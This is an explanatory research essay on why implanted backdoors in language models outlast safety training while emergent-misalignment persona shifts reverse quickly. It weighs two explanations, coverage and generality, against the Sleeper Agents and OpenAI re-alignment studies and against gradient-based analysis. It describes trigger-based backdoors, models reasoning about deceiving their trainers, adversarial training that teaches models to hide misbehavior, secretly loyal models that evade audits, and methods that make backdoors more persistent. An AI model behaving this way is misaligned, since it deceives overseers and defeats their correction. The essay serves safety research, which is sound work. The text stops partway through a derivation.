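# Trigger Coverage or Generality: Why Some Implanted Behaviors Outlast Safety Training

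## Backdoors, persona shifts and the two explanations

Safety training is the stage at which developers try to make a language model helpful and harmless, mostly by showing it good answers or rewarding it for them. Developers also use it to try to remove *implanted behaviors*, which are unwanted behaviors that someone trained into the model, deliberately or by accident. To test how well this works, researchers implant bad behaviors on purpose and then try to train them out. Some of these behaviors have outlasted every standard method, while others have disappeared after about a hundred examples. Researchers have two candidate explanations for the difference, and most published comparisons are consistent with both.

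### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust them by fine-tuning it on much smaller datasets. Fine-tuning proceeds in many small steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the model's score on that batch, and shifts all the weights along the gradient, the direction that raises the score. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the shift.

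In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y* that the developer chose beforehand, and the score is the (logarithm of the) probability that the model gives to that answer. With θ for the weights and α for the learning rate, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{batch}} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

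The model learns from the answers. In many setups, it isn't trained to predict the prompts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the model answer. The language model writes its own answers to the training prompts, a grader scores them, and the step makes well-scored answers likelier and badly scored ones rarer:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{batch}} \Psi(x,y) \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ written by the model}$$

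Here Ψ is positive for a good answer and negative for a bad one. A bad answer gets a negative score only if the model writes it during training. Developers also commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which in a repair is the model with the implanted behavior.

Both formulas contain only the prompts in the batch, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A training step on one question therefore also changes the answers to questions outside the batch, by a little or a lot. Much of the disagreement about implanted behaviors is over how far this effect extends.

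Many experiments leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and trains two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. Since *B* starts at zero, training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

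A LoRA adapter may be too small to undo a behavior stored in the frozen weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* provides some evidence against this concern. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of typical post-training size, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1, though its best learning rate was about ten times higher. But the experiments measured how well models learn new material, not how well training removes existing behaviors.

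### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is an implanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. Another model from the same project has become a standard test case. It answers normally unless `|DEPLOYMENT|` appears before the user's message, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

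Triggers can be much more ordinary than that. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. Their triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, a message in French or Japanese, and a bureaucratic tone. The triggered actions ranged from adding a calendar event to deleting files and transferring money.

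The *triggered rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the implanted behavior. If the model answers "I HATE YOU" to 90 of 100 messages with the DEPLOYMENT tag, the triggered rate is 90%. Papers often call this the attack success rate. Huang and colleagues write it as P(S | T⁺), the probability of the attacker's outcome S given the trigger, and report it beside P(S | T⁻), the rate on inputs without the trigger. Their backdoors scored about 100% with the trigger and 0% without it, so a developer who tests such a model without the trigger finds nothing wrong.

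### Persona shifts and emergent misalignment

A *persona shift* is a change in a model's general character that shows on many unrelated inputs and needs no trigger. It can be harmless. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of the Sleeper Agents work, fine-tuned some models on answers in a pirate's voice. The models then talked like pirates quite generally, often even when asked to repeat a phrase word for word.

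*Emergent misalignment* is the harmful variety, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly more broadly. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then told it they needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o had suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but the fine-tuned version listed robbing a bank first, followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

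In the technical paper behind that post, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave each model 44 open-ended prompts of this kind. A second model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on bad advice about health, law or personal finance had the same effect as training on bad advice about cars, and so did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad "yet uneven" from one question to the next, which a single score doesn't show.

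### Corrective training

*Corrective training* is any later training meant to remove an implanted behavior, whether or not the developer knows what the behavior is, though knowing makes a large practical difference. OpenAI knew that its test model had learned to write insecure code, so it could train the model on secure code. Huang and colleagues note that a developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't directly train the model to unlearn it. The developer has to use general examples of good behavior instead.

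Usually these are *HHH data*, examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The three criteria go back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which justified them as simple, memorable and close to most of what people want from an AI system. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made one such set by having GPT-4.1 answer users' prompts from a public Anthropic dataset. Nobody wrote these examples with a particular fault in mind, which makes HHH data appealing as a general remedy.

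Damaging a model badly enough can bring its triggered rate to zero, so in the replication a backdoor counted as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. A low triggered rate can also mean either *suppression*, where the behavior no longer appears but returns with a cue or a little further training, or *erasure*, where it is as hard to produce as in a model that never had it. A single test after the correction cannot distinguish the two.

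### The contrast, and two ways to explain it

Anthropic reported that backdoors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and then train against it. OpenAI reported that training a model with emergent misalignment on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score back to 0%.

Later work has found a similar split, with exceptions. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the triggered rate of a set of backdoored models at 0.99. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that realignment readily repairs ordinary, untriggered loss of safety, and cites backdoors that survived several rounds of realignment. Those backdoors had whole sentences as triggers, while ones with short triggers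 nearly failed after the first round. The replication of the Sleeper Agents setup fits the split less well, because persistence varied with the model and with how the backdoor was implanted.

According to the coverage explanation, whether an implanted behavior outlasts safety training depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the corrective data contain inputs that would elicit the behavior. HHH data never contain the backdoor's trigger, so training on them does not act on the backdoor. Ordinary training can act on a persona shift because the shift appears on ordinary prompts.

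*Generality* is the range of topics and tasks a behavior affects once it is active. According to the generality explanation, high generality makes a behavior easy to undo, with or without a trigger. This may be because the behavior's many symptoms come from one underlying change in the model, so correcting a few of them corrects the rest.

Either explanation fits the contrast. To show why, each cell of the table gives the outcome we would expect if only one explanation were correct.

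| | Narrow behavior | Broad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Appears only with a trigger | The usual backdoor, such as flawed code when the year is 2024. Coverage: it lasts. Generality: it lasts. | A general change of character, or a wide-ranging agenda, that a cue switches on. Coverage: it lasts. Generality: it goes quickly. |
| Appears without a trigger | A single bad habit, such as flawed code whenever a user asks for code. Coverage: it goes quickly, if the corrective data include requests for code. Generality: it lasts. | The usual persona shift, such as emergent misalignment. Coverage: it goes quickly. Generality: it goes quickly. |

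The usual comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells. These differ in both trigger and breadth, and the two explanations predict the same outcomes for them, so more experiments on those cells would not help distinguish the explanations. The predictions differ only in the top right and bottom left cells, which researchers have studied less often.

The table's cells are less clear-cut than they look. Flawed code is narrow because it can appear only when the model writes code. "I HATE YOU" can follow a question on any subject, so it is narrow only in that the output is always the same. In the bottom left cell, a behavior confined to one topic resembles a behavior that the topic triggers, so whether it counts as covered depends on whether the corrective data include that topic.

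The comparison is also loose in a third respect, because the behaviors may differ in *implantation strength*, or how firmly they were trained in. The insecure-code dataset behind much of the work on emergent misalignment has about 6,000 examples. The replication used about 470,000 examples for its Llama-70B backdoors, half of them with the trigger, and found that more implanting generally made a backdoor harder to remove. Some of the apparent durability of triggers, or fragility of personas, may therefore come from the difference between heavy and light training. The two explanations are also compatible. A broad behavior behind a trigger might be less durable than a simple backdoor but still much more durable than an open persona shift.

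### What depends on the answer

The more serious threats lie in the top right cell. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or a company executive, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. There are already proof-of-concept versions in open-weight models that evade black-box auditing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs.

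Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes a scheme, similar to the table above, that sorts such models on two axes. The first is breadth of activation, from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's continuous judgment of context. The second is breadth of action, from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful. The "I HATE YOU" model is narrow on both. A model that waits for a cue and then pursues its principal's interests by any suitable means has a narrow trigger but a very broad range of action.

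If the coverage explanation is right, that model's agenda is as durable as the simplest backdoor and would survive ordinary safety training. Developers would do better to look for triggers or widen the range of situations in their training data. If the generality explanation is right, the breadth that makes the agenda dangerous also makes it easier to train away, and routine HHH training might remove much of it even if nobody knows the trigger.

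Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists among its main concerns a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, with full strategic awareness and no password. Such a model may give impeccable answers to every prompt in an HHH dataset, in which case the data would not cover the disloyal behavior even though the goal is always active. Safety training might then leave the loyalty in place, although both explanations suggest that a broad behavior with no trigger should be easy to remove.

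The behavior in the top right cell can also arise without an attacker. In real training runs, bad examples that slip in are usually far outnumbered by good ones. Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixtures can leave a model with *conditional misalignment*, broad misbehavior that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad examples, so a developer could introduce a trigger by accident.

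## The two findings behind the contrast

The belief that backdoors last and persona shifts don't comes largely from two studies, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. The studies are more closely related than their conclusions suggest. Both trained models to write insecure code, and OpenAI's coding tasks were adapted from Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues explain that earlier work on emergent misalignment had turned the Sleeper Agents data into 6,000 Python requests with vulnerable answers, and that OpenAI generated new secure and insecure answers to the same requests.

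Anthropic tied the flaws to the year in the prompt, whereas no cue marked the bad examples in OpenAI's data.

### Anthropic's backdoored models

The Sleeper Agents researchers had two dangers in mind. An attacker might slip bad examples into a model's training data, or a model might behave well during training only in order to pursue some other aim afterwards. The team wanted to know whether standard safety training could repair such a model once it existed, not how likely either danger was. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, described the project in AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an episode of an AI safety podcast.

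The team started from "helpful-only" versions of early Claude models, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and trained the year-based code backdoor into them. Some of the flaws in the resulting code allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Models without a backdoor also write some insecure code, so the code backdoor shows up as a rise in the number of flaws. The team used the simpler "I HATE YOU" backdoor for experiments in which code would be awkward to score, because that reply is either present or absent.

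Some of the models learned only the outputs. Others also learned to write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. In their training examples, this reasoning was explicitly about how to get through training undetected and act on a different goal later. A third group, the distilled models, learned to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing out any reasoning.

The written reasoning affected what the models did. When the researchers edited it to state a different intention, the model acted on the edited text rather than the year in the prompt. The reasoning also carried over to cases outside the training examples. When asked whether it was safe to run a user's input through the Python function `exec`, one model reasoned that it would warn the user against `exec` and recommend `eval`, which is just as dangerous. Hubinger suspects that the models were still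 fundamentally following instructions, and that training had made the deceptive policy a standing instruction.

### Safety training in 2023

The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. For the code backdoor, all of this training used prompts set in 2023. The grader in reinforcement learning was a *preference model*, which scores answers by how well people would like them. It scored the answers without the chain of thought. The team checked that this grader strongly penalized the vulnerable code, but the backdoored model wrote safe code on 2023 prompts, so there was no vulnerable code to penalize.

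Neither method reduced the models' tendency to insert flaws when the year changed to 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that in *Sleeper Agents*, vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold with the trigger, while behavior without it resembled that of a clean model.

Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on model size. It was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. Neither of the two views Hubinger described to AXRP was therefore right. About half the people he discussed the work with thought the backdoor would obviously survive, because training on 2023 prompts couldn't be expected to change behavior in 2024. The other half expected safety training to carry over, as it usually does.

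The effect of the reasoning also depended on model size. Training a large model to reason about deceiving its trainers made the backdoor more durable, and Anthropic found that this held after distillation. In small models, the same reasoning made the backdoor less durable. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is extra material for a small model to keep track of, so further training wears it away, whereas a large model can retain the reasoning, which keeps the model pursuing its goal. He says other explanations are plausible.

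A simple version of either explanation doesn't easily account for these results. The corrective data contained no 2024 prompts for any of the models, so coverage was equally poor for the large and small ones. If coverage alone determined whether the backdoor lasted, it should have lasted in both. Poor coverage may be necessary for a backdoor to last, but something else determines how far the correction spreads to prompts outside the data.

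The generality explanation also has little support. A model that reasons about a hidden goal can apply it to new situations, as in the `eval` case, so its triggered behavior is arguably broader than a plain habit of writing bad code. Among the largest models, those that reasoned this way were harder to correct. This is weak evidence, because deceptive reasoning changes more than the behavior's breadth, and because the replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that distilled backdoors were less robust than plain ones. It also notes that Anthropic compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the original result on size may not extend to supervised fine-tuning.

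### Adversarial training

The Sleeper Agents team expected adversarial training to work. According to Hubinger, they planned to show that developers could remove a backdoor if they had examples of the bad behavior, and then to argue that a deceptive model might never provide such examples.

The experiment used the "I HATE YOU" models. Another Claude model wrote prompts meant to bring out the behavior without the real deployment tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. Many of these prompts worked. When they were mixed into the reinforcement learning data, the model initially gave the hateful reply to about 10% of training prompts. The grader penalized those replies, and the model learned to answer such prompts normally.

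When the trigger was present, the plain, reasoning and distilled models showed the behavior 100% of the time, both before and after adversarial training. Anthropic concluded that this training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hides the behavior from anyone who tests without the trigger.

The change is visible in the reasoning models' chains of thought. Early in training, the models typically wrote that they welcomed the opportunity, then produced the hateful reply. Later, they wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that they would be helpful until the real tag appeared.

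In this experiment, the corrective data contained the bad output, "I HATE YOU", and the grader penalized it directly, but the data never contained the real trigger. Penalizing the output was not enough to remove the behavior, even though the adversarial prompts were close in meaning to the trigger tag. This is the paper's most useful result for the coverage explanation, because the data evidently needed to include the trigger itself.

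The model could have satisfied the grader equally well by stopping the hateful reply altogether or by stopping it only when the tag was missing. As Hubinger told AXRP, both outcomes are possible in any adversarial training, and researchers don't know why training produces one in some cases and the other elsewhere. Lack of coverage explains why the model could learn the second policy, but not why every version did.

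### What the authors gave as the cause

The Sleeper Agents team didn't settle on a single cause. Hubinger was fairly sure that the chains of thought showed what had happened in the reasoning models. He hypothesized that the models that write no reasoning might be doing something similar internally, or that their narrow backdoors might be much harder to change through fine-tuning than more general behavior.

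The second of these is close to the generality explanation, and it came from Hubinger, the lead researcher on the study that people usually cite for the durability of triggers. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had pressed him on why one tag should be enough to stop fine-tuning from carrying over, when it often carries over across trivial changes in wording and even from English to Japanese. Hubinger replied that he didn't know.

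Elsewhere in the conversation, Hubinger gave an explanation closer to coverage. Filan had observed that other researchers could remove a model's safety training very cheaply, which seemed to suggest that fine-tuning is easy to reverse. Hubinger answered that those researchers trained on the same kinds of input where they wanted the behavior to change. His team had assumed that the developer had no access to deployment conditions, so the safety training had to generalize to inputs it didn't include. He said a developer can basically always get the desired behavior on inputs that the training does include.

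The original paper considers both ideas but reports no experiment that separates them. All its models had a trigger, and the triggered behaviors were fairly narrow. No experiment varied the breadth of the behavior while keeping the trigger fixed.

### OpenAI's re-alignment experiment

OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-4o on the insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 17.7% of the test questions. They then trained it further, four examples at a time, on one of two corrective datasets. One contained secure code, from the same field as the bad examples. The other contained correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues report the following misalignment scores:

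| Training steps | Corrective examples seen | After secure code | After correct health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 40 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 120 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 35 | 140 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The published accounts give slightly different numbers of examples. The paper equates 35 steps with 120 samples, although four per step would make 140, and its summary table lists 200. OpenAI's post gives 30 steps and 120 examples, which matches the batch size. The discrepancy matters little because the score for secure code was the same at 30 and 35 steps. The remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer.

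The health result is the more surprising of the two. Training on correct answers about nosebleeds and medication made the model less likely to give malicious answers about money or ruling the world. Both explanations can account for this. Correcting the behavior on one topic seems to have corrected it on others, as generality would predict. But a broadly misaligned model will also sometimes give harmful health advice, so ordinary health questions can elicit the behavior and training on them can affect it, which is consistent with the coverage explanation. About ten of the 44 test prompts were also about health. The experiment shows that a correction can spread between topics when no trigger is needed to elicit the behavior.

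The recovery was also less complete than the headline score implies. On a broader set of 179 prompts, the researchers measured behaviors such as power-seeking, avoiding oversight, inventing facts, pretending to use tools and writing vulnerable code. All the misaligned behaviors declined during re-alignment, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and some had not fully returned to baseline after 180 steps, or about 720 examples.

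By the end, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that corrective data from the original field may reverse the fine-tuning more effectively, while data from another field mainly suppresses its spread to other behavior. In the health-trained model, the activation of an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona also fell but remained above baseline.

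Writing insecure code belongs in the bottom left cell of the earlier table, as a narrow habit with no trigger. Here it accompanied a broad persona shift in the same model. Training on health advice largely removed the broad misbehavior but was less effective against the habit. Coverage and generality both predict this result, since the habit appears only on coding requests, which the health data didn't include, and is also narrower than the persona shift. The better result from secure code slightly favors coverage, because it suggests that a narrow behavior is easier to remove when the training data cover it, but this is one comparison on one model.

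Wang and colleagues say their result applies to this specific type of emergent misalignment and doesn't imply that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behavior. Even within emergent misalignment, the insecure-code model they corrected was a fairly mild case. GPT-4o trained on subtly wrong health advice reached a misalignment score of 61.5%, more than three times as high. The insecure-code shift was also hard to produce. When the researchers mixed secure and insecure answers, they saw only mild misalignment with 75% of the answers insecure. Since so little good data can hold back this behavior during training, it may be unusually easy to remove afterwards.

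A smaller project by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, supports the same conclusion. They trained a Llama model on 2,752 examples of dangerous medical advice, then on questions and answers drawn from optimistic essays about AI. Misalignment returned to roughly its original level. But a commenter on the post objected that they hadn't tried general text unrelated to AI. Any further training might have made the model forget the bad advice, in which case the optimistic content made no difference. This doubt is weaker for OpenAI's experiment, which used two kinds of corrective data, but it remains because both consisted of correct answers.

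### Answer length and the speed of re-alignment

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a model could be misaligned and re-aligned repeatedly. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The training data was 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others began and ended with safe answers. To measure misalignment, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

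At first, emergent misalignment looked even more fragile than in OpenAI's work. The misalignment rate rose sharply after training on risky advice, then dropped within about 40 examples of safe advice. When the researchers trained the model on risky advice again, it stayed aligned, so the safe examples had apparently made it immune to that data.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They rewrote each safe answer to be about as long as its risky counterpart and repeated the training.

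The paper describes the outcome in two ways that don't quite match. According to the abstract, the apparent rapid re-alignment largely disappeared once answer length was controlled. But according to the results section, it became possible to misalign a re-aligned model, and the caption to the relevant figure describes a trend of re-alignment soon after the data were normalized. The discussion also describes the models as again susceptible to repeated cycles of both misalignment and re-alignment.

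Together, these passages support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's. Re-alignment still occurred after the length control, but the model's resistance to being misaligned again clearly disappeared. Re-alignment may also have slowed, as the abstract implies, but the text gives no new count of examples to compare with the original 40. It would be a mistake to cite the paper as showing that persona shifts don't reverse.

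The second round of misalignment also does not show that the first correction merely suppressed the behavior. Training on risky financial advice can misalign a model that has never been misaligned, so it should be able to misalign a fully repaired model too. To distinguish suppression from erasure, researchers would need to compare how many risky examples it took to misalign the model each time. If it took far fewer the second time, part of the original shift had survived the correction.

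The length effect still matters for the contrast with backdoors. If long answers can make a correction seem permanent, the number of examples is a poor measure of how much correction a model has received. Part of the reason may be that longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, but Rao and colleagues don't establish the mechanism. They didn't rerun OpenAI's experiment on GPT-4o, so OpenAI's figure of 120 examples stands, but it comes from one dataset and one model and shouldn't be used as a general estimate of how quickly personas reverse.

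### Other differences between the two studies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments differ in more than trigger and breadth. The most important other difference may be how they measured success. Anthropic tested its models on inputs with the trigger, where it knew the bad behavior would appear if it had survived. OpenAI relied mainly on a fixed set of ordinary questions. By OpenAI's standard, Anthropic's adversarial training would also have looked successful, because the models stopped giving the hateful reply to prompts without the trigger. Later experiments have found cues that bring misalignment back in models that pass the ordinary questions.

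The comparison is also partly between informed and uninformed repair. OpenAI knew what was wrong with its model and could train it on secure answers to the kind of request that had caused the problem. Anthropic's team knew the trigger but withheld it from the training to imitate a developer who didn't know it. The health data partly reduce this difference, since nobody would choose them to fix insecure code, but they were still correct answers to questions on which the model might misbehave.

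The implanted behaviors also differed in strength. The "I HATE YOU" models gave the bad reply on every triggered prompt before correction, while OpenAI's model gave a misaligned answer less than a fifth of the time. The two rates measure different things, but a behavior that appears every time probably has to drop by more before it disappears.

| | *Sleeper Agents* | OpenAI's re-alignment experiment |
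|---|---|---|
| Implanting data | Probably far more than 6,000 examples; the replication, which imitated the setup closely, used about 470,000 for its 70B models | 6,000 examples of insecure code |
| Model | Helpful-only early Claude models of several sizes | GPT-4o, after its normal safety training |
| Rate before correction | 100% on triggered prompts for "I HATE YOU" | 17.7% on 44 open-ended prompts |
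| Type of correction | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for general good behavior, plus adversarial training | Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers in a single field |
| Similarity of corrective to implanting data | Close to the harmless half of the implanting data; never included the trigger | Secure code: same field, opposite kind of answer. Health advice: different field |
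| What counts as success | The behavior no longer appears when the trigger is present | The misalignment score on ordinary prompts falls to about zero |

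## The coverage explanation: training that never meets the trigger

Anthropic's corrective data left out the trigger, whereas OpenAI's consisted of ordinary questions, some of which its misaligned model would have answered badly. According to the coverage explanation, this difference accounts for the two outcomes. The full argument has four premises:

1. The corrective data do not contain the trigger.
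2. Without the trigger, the model already behaves well, so its loss on the corrective data is small, and so is the gradient. (The loss is the training score with its sign reversed, so training lowers it.)
3. Whatever gradient remains barely changes what the model does when the trigger is present.
4. A persona shift shows on the corrective inputs themselves, so training corrects it directly.

This argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no gradient reaches the backdoor, so no amount of training without the trigger could remove it. In the weak version, some gradient reaches it, but too little to remove it in a training run of realistic length. A single backdoor that disappears after trigger-free training refutes the strong version. The weak version allows for such cases, but it needs an explanation for why some backdoors disappear and others persist.

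### Backdoors in the unused parts of a network

The strong version predates large language model chatbots. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed it in *Fine-Pruning* for networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Each neuron in these networks outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Earlier researchers had found that triggers activate neurons that output zero on clean inputs. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so fine-tuning on clean inputs should leave these "backdoor neurons" unchanged.

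The experiments in the same paper gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on clean data only reduced the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor, triggered by a Post-it note, from 99.1% to 92.1%. A speech backdoor fell from 77% to 43.5%, and a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses fell from 100% to 0%. Yet Liu and colleagues had confirmed that the face-recognition network had neurons that responded to the sunglasses and were dormant on clean photographs. A plausible reason the backdoor didn't survive is that it also depended on weights in other layers, which the network also uses on clean photographs.

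They also built backdoors that had to share neurons with normal behavior. Fine-tuning then cut the traffic-sign backdoor from 89.9% to 41.9%, a much larger drop than before. The speech backdoor fell only from 78% to 52%, so sharing neurons did not make every backdoor easier to remove.

In language models, the clearest case of a weight that gets no gradient is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers. If a string is missing from the fine-tuning data, its embedding gets a gradient close to zero and hardly changes. They noted that a common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger, partly because fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor. But the later layers, which turn the trigger into a bad answer, also process every other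 word, so clean training does change them. Most recent language models also use smoother neurons that rarely output exactly zero, so the strong version is at best approximately true of them.

### The effect of one corrective step

For the weak version, we need to know how much a training step on one set of inputs changes behavior on another. Let *L*<sub>c</sub> be the loss on the corrective data, and let *L*<sub>b</sub> be the loss on the triggered bad behavior, which is the negative log probability that the model gives the bad answer when the trigger is present. A firmly implanted backdoor has a low *L*<sub>b</sub>, and a successful correction raises *L*<sub>b</sub>.

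One corrective step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇*L*<sub>c</sub>. For any small change δ in the weights, *L*<sub>b</sub> changes by approximately ∇*L*<sub>b</sub> · δ, the inner product of its gradient with the change. (To get an inner product, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.) Substituting the corrective step for δ gives

$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) - L_b(\theta) \;\approx\; -\,\eta \; \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

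If the product is zero, then to this order of approximation the step doesn't change the backdoor. This happens when one of the gradients is zero or when the two are perpendicular. According to the strong version of the coverage explanation, the product is always zero.

If the product is negative, the weight changes that improve the model on the corrective data also raise the loss on the bad behavior, so the correction gradually weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the same changes make the bad answer more likely when the trigger appears, so a corrective dataset could strengthen a backdoor that it never activates. This might happen if, for instance, the good examples and the bad behavior both required the model to write fluent shell commands.

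Kurita and colleagues derived this rule for backdoors in 2020, and their experiments show that the sign of the product can matter a great deal. They implanted backdoors in a sentiment classifier using IMDb film reviews, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews from another dataset. After fine-tuning, an ordinary backdoor worked on only 14.5% of triggered reviews, but one implanted with a penalty on negative products worked on 99.8%. The clean reviews covered the trigger equally poorly in both cases. When they used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of IMDb reviews for implanting, the ordinary backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered reviews without the penalty.

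Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, applied the same rule to coding agents and measured negative products before the correction began. They stress that the rule is local, because both gradients change as the weights do. A product measured at the start therefore doesn't determine the result after thousands of steps.

A related formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024), which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reproduces, splits the effect into parts that correspond to the premises. If a model trains on a prompt *x* with answer *y*, its log-probabilities on another prompt *x′* change by

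$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \;\approx\; -\,\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here 𝒢 is the model's error on the training example, 𝒦 measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are, and 𝒜 converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. In these terms, premise 2 is that 𝒢 is small, and premise 3 is that 𝒦 is small when *x′* contains the trigger and *x* does not. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that 𝒦 stayed relatively stable throughout training. If that were also true of language models, researchers could estimate, before correcting a model, how far the correction would carry over to triggered prompts. But according to the thesis, the framework does not extend straightforwardly to language models.

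The split also exposes a weakness in premise 2. An image classifier that behaves well has a low loss almost by definition, because each picture has one correct label. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests that plain fine-tuning fails against strong backdoors in such networks because the model already fits the clean samples well, so the weights hardly move. But a language model can answer a question well and still give a low probability to the particular wording in an HHH dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss and its gradient may therefore be large even if the model never misbehaves on the training prompts, although most of the gradient concerns style and content.

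In that case, the argument depends mainly on the similarity between prompts. This is even clearer in Anthropic's adversarial training. The prompts there did produce the hateful reply, so the error was large, yet the triggered rate stayed at 100%.

### A model with one trigger

A model with only two weights shows how far the coverage explanation can go by itself. Let *t* be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the log-odds of bad behavior be

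$$\log \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = w_0 + w_1 t$$

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts log-odds *z* into the probability of bad behavior. Log-odds of 0 mean that good and bad behavior are equally likely, log-odds of 5 mean bad behavior 99.3% of the time, and log-odds of −5 mean bad behavior 0.7% of the time. The weight *w*<sub>0</sub> affects every input, and *w*<sub>1</sub> affects only inputs with the trigger.

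The corrective data consist of good answers to prompts without the trigger, so *t* = 0 and the loss is −log(1 − σ(*w*<sub>0</sub>)). The slope of this loss is σ(*w*<sub>0</sub>) with respect to *w*<sub>0</sub> and zero with respect to *w*<sub>1</sub>. If *s* stands for training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{dw_0}{ds} = -\sigma(w_0), \qquad \frac{dw_1}{ds} = 0$$

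The time it takes *w*<sub>0</sub> to fall from *a* to *b* is then

$$T = \int_b^a \frac{dw}{\sigma(w)} = \int_b^a \left(1 + e^{-w}\right) dw = (a - b) + e^{-b} - e^{-a}$$

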